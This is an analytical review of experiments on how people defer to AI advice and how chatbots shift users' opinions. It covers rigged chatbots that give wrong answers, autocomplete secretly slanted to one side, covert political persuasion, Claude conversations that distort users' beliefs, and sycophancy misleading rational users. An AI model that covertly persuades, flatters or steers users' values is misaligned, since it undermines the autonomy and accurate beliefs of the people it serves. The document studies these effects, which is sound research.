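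Separate judgment is weakest when the AI is wrong. In those cases, it was 11.89 points less accurate than the judgment of people who received AI advice. It was more accurate overall because it was 10.4 points better when the AI was right, which was 77% of the time. If those two differences stayed the same, the overall advantage would disappear if the AI were right only about 53% of the time.

Separate judgments can still have correlated errors. The tie-breakers could not have been influenced by the AI's answers, yet they endorsed its mistakes 47% of the time, probably because the same cases are hard for people and machines. Keeping people apart stops advice from raising r in the averaging formula, but r may already be well above zero.

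The method also needs a second person in roughly 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. This makes the comparison somewhat unfair, because the old procedure uses only one person and an AI in every case. Part of the 4.45-point advantage may come from the extra person rather than from independence. A fairer test would also give a second opinion to people who had seen the advice, and measure how much of the advantage remained.

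Berger and colleagues suggest reserving the best experts for the disputed cases, which would limit the cost. But the tie-breaker has to be competent. In a test of whether hotel reviews were fake, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. If their errors were independent, the procedure would be right about 69% of the time, so anyone who cared only about accuracy would have done better to follow the AI.

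The procedure also requires answers that are easy to compare. It is easy to tell whether a radiologist and an AI agree on whether a scan shows cancer, but harder to tell whether two long answers about changing careers agree.

### Asking several AIs

Most people who want another opinion on a chatbot's answer have no colleague to ask, but they can easily ask another chatbot. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested whether this helps. In the main part of their experiment, 260 people in Japan predicted whether someone earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. Each person judged 50 cases of one kind, answering each case before and after reading advice from one, three or five AI advisers.

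The advisers were decision trees, simple programs that reach a prediction through a series of questions about the case. Each was right exactly 70% of the time, and GPT-4o wrote explanations of their predictions. People with three advisers were more accurate than people with one when predicting income (73.7% against 70.6%) and dating (a median of 68% against 64%). The difference for reoffending was not significant. Five advisers were not significantly better than one in any task, although with about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small gain.

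Agreement among the advisers had a large effect. The table shows what people with three advisers did when their first answer differed from the majority's.

| | Unanimous advisers | Divided advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Income: adopted the majority's correct answer | 90% | 46% |
| Income: kept their own correct answer | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending: adopted the majority's correct answer | 54% | 31% |
| Reoffending: kept their own correct answer | 42% | 75% |
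| Dating: adopted the majority's correct answer | 59% | 37% |
| Dating: kept their own correct answer | 32% | 65% |

People followed unanimous advisers more often, whether the advice was right or wrong. A single dissenter made it much easier for people to keep a correct answer, but also led them to ignore more good advice. When five advisers split three to two, people were no more accurate after reading the advice than before.

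These people had all committed to an answer before seeing any advice, and many still gave up correct ones. Answering first is therefore not enough to preserve independent judgment if people can revise their answers afterwards. The procedure that Berger and colleagues examined avoids this problem by never showing people the AI's answer.

Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the effect to pressure to conform, and a few participants said they felt they had to go along with the majority. On average, though, participants reported little pressure, and no more with five advisers than with one. Many may instead have reasoned that three advisers are more likely to be right than one. The researchers also did not choose which cases would produce agreement, so some of the difference may come from the cases themselves.

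Following a unanimous panel is often reasonable. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right in 34.3% of cases and all three are wrong in 2.7%. A unanimous answer is therefore correct about 93% of the time. If someone gave up a correct answer because such a panel disagreed, the mistake would be mostly bad luck.

Disagreement can likewise make advisers seem less reliable as a group than they are. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) start from an old result that a majority of independent advisers becomes more reliable as their number grows, if each is right more often than not. They calculate how often a user would see a split with at least two advisers on each side. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right,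 yet the user sees such a split in about 61% of cases. A close vote should still lower a user's confidence. When 14 advisers are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right in about 94% of cases, but only in about 85% of those where the vote is eight to six.

All these figures assume that the advisers' errors are independent, but AI advisers often share training data and make related mistakes. If three advisers always agreed, their shared answer would be correct 70% of the time instead of 93%. The user would see three matching answers in either case, so they would need to know how often the advisers had been wrong together before deciding how much to trust them.

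## How often do people accept a model's answer without judging it?

Nobody can check everything they believe, and the philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that it would often be irrational to try. He held that if you have good reason to think an expert has good reasons for a belief, you have good reason to share it, even if you could not follow the expert's evidence. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone, so physicists would know less if they refused to rely on one another.

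The argument also applies to a language model if its users have good reason to think it reliable on the question they are asking. This is harder to judge for a model than for a person. A patient knows that a cardiologist trained in treating hearts, holds a licence and works among colleagues who would probably notice repeated mistakes. A model answers questions about hearts, tax and old films in equally fluent prose, so a user who finds it reliable on one subject learns little about its reliability on another.

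### Appropriate reliance

Reliance on a model is appropriate when people accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones.

| | Person accepts the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

People make both kinds of mistake, and Berger and colleagues found that they often reject correct advice. To work out how the two mistakes combine, those researchers use a hit rate, which is how often people follow right advice, and a false-alarm rate, which is how often they follow wrong advice. If a person alone is right with probability h and the AI with probability a, and their errors are independent, the person's accuracy after advice is:

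ha + h(1 − a)(1 − false-alarm rate) + (1 − h)a × hit rate

The first term covers cases where both are right. The second covers cases where the person rightly keeps their own answer, and the third covers cases where they rightly give it up.

Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 80%. A wary person who follows half of the right advice and a tenth of the wrong advice is right 74.8% of the time. A credulous person who follows 90% of the right advice and 80% of the wrong advice does better, at 79.2%. If the AI is right only half the time, the wary person scores 67% and the credulous one 54%. Whether it is a good policy to accept nearly everything therefore depends on how accurate the AI is.

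The two-by-two table also classifies each case by how it turned out. Someone who always follows an adviser that is right nine times in ten will be counted as over-relying on it one time in ten, and may have no way of doing better. Over-reliance shows poor judgment only if the person could have noticed the mistake.

### Puzzles with a rigged chatbot

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave seven puzzles like this to each of 1,372 people, mostly in three experiments. Most participants could consult a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation.

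In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could use the chatbot, which they opened for just over half of the puzzles. After opening it, they gave its answer 93% of the time when it was right and 80% of the time when it was wrong. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right, a gain of 25 points, and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, a loss of 14 points (the paper's abstract gives 15). People with the chatbot also rated their confidence higher, at 77 out of 100 compared with 65 for people working alone. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident.

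In the second experiment, some people had only 30 seconds per puzzle, which lowered accuracy with and without the chatbot. Among people who consulted the chatbot at least twice, those under time pressure answered correctly 71% of the time when it was right and 12% when it was wrong. For those who could take their time, the figures were 80% and 20%.

In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned straight away whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, 92% compared with 88%, so they were better at telling the two apart.

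Wrong advice still hurt the participants who received pay and feedback. Each participant did one puzzle without the chatbot, and 64% of this group solved it. When the chatbot was wrong, the group solved 46% of the puzzles, a drop of about 19 points. In the control group, the drop was about 12 points, from 42% to 31%. Pay and feedback therefore made people more accurate overall but didn't reduce the harm from wrong answers. Shaw and Nave introduced the two together, so it is unclear which mattered more. The feedback alone would have revealed that the chatbot made mistakes.

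### Is it "surrender"?

Shaw and Nave call it cognitive surrender when people adopt an AI's answer as their own with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, such as using a calculator for a sum while staying in charge of the reasoning. Across their experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they gave its answer 73% of the time, and Shaw and Nave count every one of those answers as surrender.

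But they recorded people's answers, not how carefully people had thought. The chatbot gave the puzzle's intuitive wrong answer, 10 cents, and people working alone were wrong 54% of the time, so some participants would have given that answer anyway. Others may have read the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing, in which case they did judge the answer, but badly.

The fall in accuracy measures harm better than the 80% follow rate because it compares people who had the chatbot with people who did not. But the 14.3-point fall is an average over all the puzzles, and people opened the chatbot on 52.8% of them. If the chatbot had no effect when unopened, accuracy fell by about 27 points (14.3 / 0.528) on the puzzles where people opened it.

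The third experiment is the best evidence that "surrender" is the right word. People who had a reason to be careful rejected twice as many wrong answers, so the others had probably not checked as well as they could have. Checking was also easy, since a 10-cent ball would mean a $1.10 bat and a total of $1.20 instead of $1.10.

The rigged error rate weakens the case for it. Participants had no warning that the chatbot would be wrong about half the time, and anyone used to ChatGPT would have expected better on short puzzles. Even so, people scored higher on average with this chatbot (51%, the mean of the 71.0% and the 31.5%) than people working alone (46%). If people had kept using it in the same way, access to it would have lowered their scores only if it had been right less than about 36% of the time. The experiments therefore estimate what happens when a chatbot is wrong, but not how often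 chatbots mislead people in ordinary use, which also depends on how often chatbots are wrong and whether users have learned to expect it.

Shaw and Nave accept much of this. They write that deferring to a more accurate system may be the best policy, and Shaw describes the puzzles as "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (Dolan, 2026). But "surrender" implies that people gave up something they should have kept. For many of these answers, "over-reliance" describes what the researchers observed without guessing at what people were thinking.

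### Fewer people say "I don't know"

People also have to judge whether they know enough to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested this with 3,132 people in five experiments, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Each person got six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers picked details that their chatbot, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

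In the first experiment, people without the chatbot declined to answer 36% of the time, and people who could consult it declined 6% of the time. In a repeat with wrong answers written in advance, the figures were 44% and 3%. The rate also fell, from 35% to 1%, when the AI's answer appeared on the screen without people asking for help.

In one experiment that also measured confidence, people who had the chatbot and no money at stake were right 10% of the time and rated their confidence at 76 on average, while those without the chatbot were right 28% of the time and rated theirs at 30. The researchers then offered some participants 10 cents for each right answer, took 10 cents for each wrong one and paid nothing for declining. These incentives made little difference to how often people declined. In a later experiment, the researchers reminded participants of the stakes before every question,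 which raised the share of questions declined from 2% to 8% among people with the chatbot and from 32% to 41% among people without it.

The participants who deferred to the chatbot's bad advice did not know how bad it was, so they could still have been delegating sensibly, though Marcoccia and colleagues argue otherwise. With these payments, answering was worthwhile for anyone who thought they were more likely to be right than wrong, and people with the chatbot and money at stake rated their confidence at 74 on average. They acted reasonably on a mistaken belief, and the belief wasn't absurd, because three leading models that the researchers tried often answered all but the hardest question correctly. The experiments establish that people seldom treat a fluent answer on an obscure subject as a reason for doubt.

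### Medical questions

People accept a model's answer less often when they have already given their own. For *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) recruited 162 people online who said they had medical training or clinical experience. Participants answered sample questions from the US medical licensing exam, read an analysis by one of eight models, and could then change their answers. Across 939 responses, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%.

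People changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 2.81% of cases on average. The rate ranged from zero with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 6.6% with a small model. Fewer than half of people's first answers were correct, so they abandoned roughly 6% of their correct answers.

Participants' bigger problem was relying on the models too little. They switched to the right answer in only 36% of cases where they were wrong and the model was right, and moved to a wrong answer in 10% of cases where they were right and the model was wrong. They scored 57.5%, but would have scored 65% by copying every model answer. This is nearly the reverse of the puzzle experiments, where people who opened the chatbot usually gave its answer. Committing to an answer first may have made these participants less willing to change it, and their training may have helped them spot mistakes. They also had to read the analysis, whereas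 people in the puzzle experiments opened the chatbot by choice, probably often because they were stuck.

Cheng and colleagues attribute some of the abandoned answers to what they call rhetorical misalignment, in which a model presents information in a way that leads people to a worse decision than the information supports. They measure it as the difference between how well an ideal reasoner would do with the model's information and how well the person does. One participant gave up a correct answer because a phrase about the cell cycle in the analysis seemed to point to another option. Another did so after the model mentioned possible hearing loss in a patient who reported hearing well.

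These examples are suggestive, but the experiment with people cannot separate the effects of wording and content, because the analyses differed in both. Some people changed their answers because the model was wrong, and rhetoric isn't needed to explain those changes. The researchers also classed 59% of the coded explanations as showing authority bias, because participants had treated the AI as an expert or a reliable source. Hardwig's argument implies that deferring to a source that is right more often than you are is not in itself a bias.

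To isolate the effect of wording, Cheng and colleagues had models present the same facts in their own words, then asked another language model to respond first as a rational reader and then as a biased one. The rational reader's advantage was under one percentage point for the five larger models and up to 6.4 points for the small ones. Because these readers were simulated, a proper test would give real participants the same facts in the model's wording and in neutral wording.

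*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which researchers recruited practising physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 and planted errors in the model suggestions that some of them received. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. One group received error-free suggestions. The other group's suggestions contained serious errors, in three of the six cases according to the medical newsletter AI-Rx. The physicians who received the errors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The gap was 18.3 points for the diagnosis that physicians ranked first.

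AI-Rx presents this as the harm done by using AI, but both groups had ChatGPT. Without a third group that had no AI, we can't tell whether physicians given flawed advice did worse than they would have with no advice. The trial shows that neither a course on AI nor the freedom to ignore its advice was enough to protect them from its mistakes. A real model's errors might be easier or harder to notice than planted ones, and would probably affect fewer than half the cases.

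### Personal advice

Questions about careers or relationships seldom have a known correct answer, so researchers ask whether people follow the advice and how they fare afterwards. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) report a trial they ran with 2,302 people for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Most participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had sought personal advice said they had followed it.

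In the control group, which had only discussed hobbies, 59.5% also said that they had followed the chatbot's advice. A suggestion about gardening is easy to take up, and some people may say yes because they think the researchers expect it. The trial had no human advisers, so the 16-point difference between the groups doesn't show whether people follow an AI's advice more than a friend's. The chatbot may also have advised some participants to do what they already intended to do.

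Luettgau and colleagues are most concerned that people did not become more cautious when more was at stake. Among those with the most severe problems, 62% still reported following the advice, and the rate did not clearly depend on how consequential or hard to reverse the recommended action was. But caution should depend on how good the advice is, and good advice about a serious problem is worth following. A filter checked the chatbot's messages for harmful advice, and a later review found that only 0.09% were potentially harmful. People who followed nearly all of the advice would therefore have had little reason to regret it, although a slanted model could also steer people who are this willing to follow advice.

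The advice did not do them much good either. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed personal problems felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies. By the follow-up, the two groups did not differ in well-being.

Trust in a chatbot may grow with repeated use. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind team had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Participants said they were a little more willing to take its advice after each session, and rated it as more competent and useful. By the end, they were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. But everyone in the study used a chatbot, so some of the change could come from getting used to the topic or the questionnaire.

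Akbulut and colleagues also varied whether the chatbot knew anything about the person. Luettgau and colleagues had found that access to personal details raised the share of people who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. In Akbulut and colleagues' five-day study, people with personalised chatbots were less willing to take advice after the first session than people without them, but the gap then narrowed for those whose chatbot had their survey answers. At the end, everyone did a task designed to catch uncritical acceptance, in which an AI suggested unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible. Personalisation did not significantly increase the number of impossible suggestions that people accepted.

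### Deference in real conversations

Outside experiments, the best available evidence comes from chat logs. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic and elsewhere, used Claude to classify 1.5 million of its conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for three ways a conversation could disempower the user: the model may encourage false beliefs, the user may leave moral judgments to the model, or the user may let it make decisions and take actions that ought to express the user's own values.

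Conversations with a severe potential to distort someone's beliefs made up 0.076% of the total, and severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and under 1% of those about software. In one pattern, people repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic interest and appeared to send the model's messages almost word for word. The model also told them how many hours to wait.

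These figures measure potential harm, since a person may ask Claude for a script and then throw it away. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm, such as regret or action based on a false belief. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 720) and actions at odds with the user's values in 0.018% (about 270). Some users who had sent messages drafted by Claude returned to write "it wasn't me". The researchers consider these rates a minimum, because most people who regret following advice have no reason to return and say so.

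The classifier adds some uncertainty to the 8% figure. Its ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and a one-level error between mild and moderate changes whether a conversation is counted.

A rate below one in a thousand is compatible with the 80% in the puzzle experiment because the two have different denominators. Shaw and Nave counted only cases in which someone consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. Sharma and colleagues counted all conversations, about 40% of which concerned software, and looked for serious effects on people's beliefs and values. Someone who asks a factual question, believes a wrong answer and leaves would look like a satisfied user in the logs.

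User satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a conversation could disempower the user. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average. These cases also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, although the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. Developers who train models on such ratings may reward the behaviour that makes people defer.

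### Do people lose skills?

People who stop judging a model's answers may also become less able to judge them. Learners may never build a skill because the model does the work, and experienced people may lose a skill they already have. The evidence differs for these two cases.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and the knowledge they retained. The effect varied with age and supervision. The paper notes that calculators and search engines brought no such decline, and attributes this to their leaving the reasoning to the student. That is plausible, but we would expect students who practise less to remember less, however they used the time they saved. The effect of supervision is encouraging because it suggests that the loss depends on how students use the tool.

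Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies. After their clinics introduced an AI that flags suspicious growths, the doctors found precancerous growths in about 22% of the examinations they did without it, down from about 28% before. Nobody assigned the AI at random, so changes in patients or workloads may have contributed to the drop. The AI recognised images and did not use language. The comparison covers only the first months after the clinics introduced the AI, so it doesn't show whether the doctors' skill would return if they worked without it for a while.

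In the week-long experiment by Liu and colleagues, students who had used ChatGPT were not clearly less creative than the control group once they worked without it, but a week is too short to rule out a slower decline. The evidence that people learn less when a model does their work is currently stronger than the evidence that language models make them lose skills permanently.

Losing a skill doesn't always matter. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but can get where they want just as well with GPS. The loss is more serious when people need the skill to catch an AI's mistakes. A doctor who has become worse at spotting growths will also be worse at noticing the ones the AI missed.

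## Can a model change users' conclusions without their noticing?

A model can influence people who believe they are working out their own view, for example by suggesting how a sentence might end or by including some considerations and leaving out others. Researchers have tested this with models they deliberately slanted and with ordinary models not instructed to favour a side. They measure changes in opinion fairly directly, but it is harder to establish whether people noticed the influence, and some studies infer this from weak evidence.

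### Autocomplete that favours one side

For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote unaided. The others used an editor that suggested a continuation whenever they paused, which they could accept word by word. The suggestions came from GPT-3, now a very old model. Hidden instructions made it argue to one group that social media was good for society and to another that it was bad.

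People with the supportive assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a later survey, 45% of people who had used the supportive assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The effects on opinion were d = 0.22 for the supportive assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. Merely having an assistant can't explain these shifts, because people moved in opposite directions depending on its slant.

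*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with more topics and better controls. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools, some with suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured it. Those who received the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the position the suggestions favoured than the control group did, on a five-point scale, according to *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026).

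In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had recorded their opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how far each person's opinion shifted. People with a slanted assistant shifted towards its side, while the control group did not shift.

About three-quarters of the people who had an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In the earlier experiment, Jakesch and colleagues found that 30% of people noticed an imbalance when the assistant argued against their view, and only 10% when it agreed with them. But asking whether suggestions are "reasonable and balanced" combines two judgments, since an argument can be reasonable without being balanced. Asking people to guess which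 side the assistant favoured would better test whether they had noticed the imbalance.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants before they wrote that the suggestions were biased, and told others afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift in opinion. So although many people failed to notice the bias, that can't be the whole reason it changed their opinions, and labeling an assistant as biased might do little to protect its users. Williams-Ceci suggests that a warning might have to appear next to each suggestion as people write.

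### Why writing the words may matter

A third group in the first experiment read a fixed list of the model's arguments and then wrote without help. Their opinions shifted less than those of people who received the arguments as suggestions while writing. If people had changed their minds only because the arguments were new or convincing, the list should have shifted opinions about as much.

Williams-Ceci offers three possible explanations. People may find it uncomfortable to have written something they don't believe, and adjust their opinion to match the text. They may work out what they think partly from what they have written, as an observer would. Or the suggestions may bring one side's arguments to mind while people are deciding what to say.

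About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, yet their opinions also moved. This fits the last explanation best, since these people had no borrowed words to justify, though they may still have written similar arguments in their own words. Jakesch and colleagues found that people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so those who accepted none probably started further from its position than the average person. If so, comparing them with the whole control group would understate how far they moved.

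The list also differed from the suggestions in that people read it once before starting, while the suggestions kept arriving and continued the sentence the person was writing. Researchers could isolate the effect of writing the words by showing the same suggestions at the same moments but preventing people from inserting them.

These assistants were much more slanted than a normal one. In the social media experiment, 86% of the complete sentences that GPT-3 suggested supported its assigned side. To achieve this, Jakesch and colleagues had to insert a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence, because the model otherwise followed any opinion the writer had already expressed strongly. So ordinary autocomplete may often reinforce a writer's existing view instead of pushing everyone the same way. The researchers also chose the topic. They measured opinions shortly after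 the writing, so we don't know how long the shift lasts.

### Moral judgments two weeks later

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, did follow people up. They recruited 53 people through the University of Hong Kong, with an average age of 23, and asked them to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were. In one scenario, a manager promotes a relative who performs poorly. Each person then discussed four scenarios with a chatbot that the researchers had told to change that person's rating. For another four, they talked to a chatbot that kept to subjects unrelated to morality. After about two weeks, 47 people returned and rated the scenarios again.

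The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the person's rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. It chose a side at random when the rating was exactly 5. The table gives the average ratings.

| | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
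| Chatbot talked about something else (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The data support an effect that persisted over the two weeks, but not the growth that Teng and colleagues describe. The ratings right after the chat and two weeks later did not differ significantly, and ratings also fell slightly for the scenarios in the last row.

Even without persuasion, extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people answer again, because some were extreme by chance. The chatbot always pushed in that direction, so this movement could be mistaken for its influence. The last row averages high and low ratings together, so their movements would cancel out and the problem wouldn't show. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses rule this explanation out. The clearest check would be to compare the persuasive chats with control scenarios whose ratings started equally high or low.

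The sample is also small. On the researchers' overall index of persuasion, the difference between the two chatbots was only just statistically significant after two weeks (p = 0.043), with two outliers removed. "Moral values" may also be too broad a description, because people rated the same scenarios each time and may have remembered their last answer. New scenarios would show whether people had changed their principles or only their verdicts on particular cases. The overall effect on how severely people thought each offender should be punished was modest and had disappeared after two weeks.

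Participants rated the two chatbots as equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues conclude from this that they were unaware of the persuasion. But someone can recognise that a chatbot is arguing for a position and still like it as much as one that makes small talk. Teng and colleagues also suggest that persuasion by AI may last longer than influence from other people, which they say usually fades within about three days. Their study didn't include human persuaders, so a friend who made the same arguments might have had just as lasting an effect.

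### Political views

Models can change political opinions when researchers tell them to persuade. Teng and colleagues cite studies in which tailored conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters on political issues when it had personal information about its audience. But such experiments usually require participants to have a conversation they might never have chosen.

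*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in ordinary chatbot use with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without telling them it was doing so. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points.

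Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a persuasive conversation. This applies to the autocomplete experiments too, since few people write about fracking outside a study. But the result doesn't mean that hidden arguments are weak when people encounter them. A single economic policy may seldom come up in eight weeks of ordinary chats, whereas a general political slant would have many more chances to appear.

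Kalla's chatbot also argued against whichever view a person held, so its influence would bring opponents closer together more than move the public one way. Someone who wanted the policy to pass would slant the model in the same direction for everyone. A shift of even one percentage point could then decide a close vote. Mor Naaman, who worked on both autocomplete experiments, told Science News that "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania" to change the outcome of an election. Swinging an election this way would require a widely used model with a consistent slant, which outsiders would have a good chance of detecting.

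A model can also take a position without being told to persuade anyone. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people in the UK to say on a scale from 0 to 10 whether feminism had not gone far enough or had gone too far. Most then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The researchers either told the model to maintain one of those two views or gave it no instruction about what position to take. They never told it to change anyone's mind. A control group recorded their own views without talking to a model.

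The model moved people towards its side whichever position it was assigned, and moved them further when that position was pro-feminist. With no assigned position, it also made people more favourable to feminism. Frantzi and colleagues take these results as a sign that the model has its own leanings and argues more effectively for positions that match them.

The two assigned positions could differ in their effect even if the model argued equally well for both. Suppose, with invented figures, that GPT-4o moves people 0.3 points towards feminism when it has no assigned position, and that an instruction adds 0.6 points in whichever direction it specifies. The pro-feminist model would then move people 0.9 points towards feminism, and the opposing model would move them only 0.3 points away from it. To find out whether the model argues better for one side, researchers should compare each assigned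 position with the model that had none, rather than with the control group.

The shift caused by the uninstructed model matters more for everyday use, because it happened without anyone trying to influence people. It does not prove that the model was unfair, since accurate information can also move average opinion in one direction, and the control group heard nobody else's arguments. A conversation with a well-informed person, or a text that both sides accepted as balanced, would be a better comparison. The experiment also covers only one topic and uses a model that newer ones surpassed long ago.

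### A thinking partner that recommends nothing

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai tested models instructed to stay out of the decision. Each of 200 American adults wrote advice for three people who had posted real dilemmas online. One poster had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying in the place they and their partner preferred. All three dilemmas set someone's own interests against their obligations to other people.

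Before writing the second piece of advice, 150 participants talked for up to ten minutes with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash, which the screen described as a "thinking partner". The researchers told the models not to recommend an action, promote any values or settle the dilemma. The other 50 read, on the same screen, a fixed text compiled from the three models' accounts of the considerations in the dilemma. Nobody used AI for the first or third piece.

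After each piece, participants read short descriptions of people with different priorities and rated from 1 to 6 how much each person resembled them. The researchers subtracted each participant's average rating, so that the scores reflected which values mattered more to the participant than others. They then calculated a measure of personal focus:

(4 × openness to change + 3 × self-enhancement)/7 − (conservation + self-transcendence)/2

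Openness to change covers independence and new experience, and self-enhancement covers success and status. Conservation covers security and tradition, and self-transcendence covers concern for others. A higher score means a person gives more weight to their own interests relative to their ties to others.

After the conversations, personal focus had risen by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than in the group that read the fixed text (d = 0.37 to 0.51), depending on the model. By the next task, the differences were between −0.06 and +0.08 points and were not statistically significant. Most of the temporary shift came from higher scores for self-enhancement. People gave more importance to ambition, but their unadjusted ratings of concern for others hardly fell.

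Rahman and colleagues suspect that the models passed on a preference for individual achievement that earlier researchers had found in the models' answers. The similar shifts with all three models are consistent with this. But the study did not measure whether the models gave ambition more attention in these conversations. People who talked to a model also spent nearly four minutes longer on the task than those who read the text, and had to put their own thoughts into words. Thinking longer about a job offer might bring ambition to mind even without a model. Researchers could test this by having a control group write notes, or talk to another person, for the same length of time.

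The researchers also did not score which option people recommended. Someone could temporarily give more weight to success and still advise the poster to stay with their partner. The experiment is therefore evidence that an ordinary model can change what people weigh up, but not that it changed their conclusions. It also did not involve participants' own dilemmas, where their priorities might be firmer or the conversations longer.

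Participants rated all three models favourably, and these ratings did not significantly predict whose priorities had shifted. A user's satisfaction with a conversation is therefore not evidence that it left their priorities unchanged. An effect that fades may also matter more than it seems, because people often consult a chatbot just before they decide.

Although people moved in the same direction on average, the researchers found no sign that they came to agree on which values mattered most. Right after the conversations, their rankings had become slightly more varied relative to the reading group's. By the third task, people who had talked to a model varied less, relative to the reading group, in how strongly they preferred some values to others, but not in which values they preferred. This was partly because variation had increased in the reading group. With only 50 people per group, the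 study could have missed a moderate convergence.

### When the bias is towards the user's own view

Sycophancy pushes different users in different directions, and researchers measure it through several behaviors. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists agreeing with false claims, endorsing a user's actions in a quarrel, supporting their politics, and failing to question how they describe a situation. A model can do the last of these without praising the user.

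Batista and Griffiths (2026) argue in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that a sycophantic model can mislead even a perfectly rational user through the examples it chooses. They adapted a classic puzzle in which people see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to discover the rule. Many guess "even numbers rising by two", but in this version the rule was that all three numbers are even.

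Suppose the numbers go up to 20 and someone thinks these two rules are equally likely. There are 8 sequences of even numbers rising by two, and 1,000 sequences of any three even numbers if order matters and numbers can repeat. If the chatbot gives 8-10-12 as an example, the chance of drawing that sequence at random is 1 in 8 under the narrow rule and 1 in 1,000 under the broad one. It is 125 times more likely under the narrow rule, so a rational person who believes the example was drawn at random becomes over 99% sure of the wrong answer.

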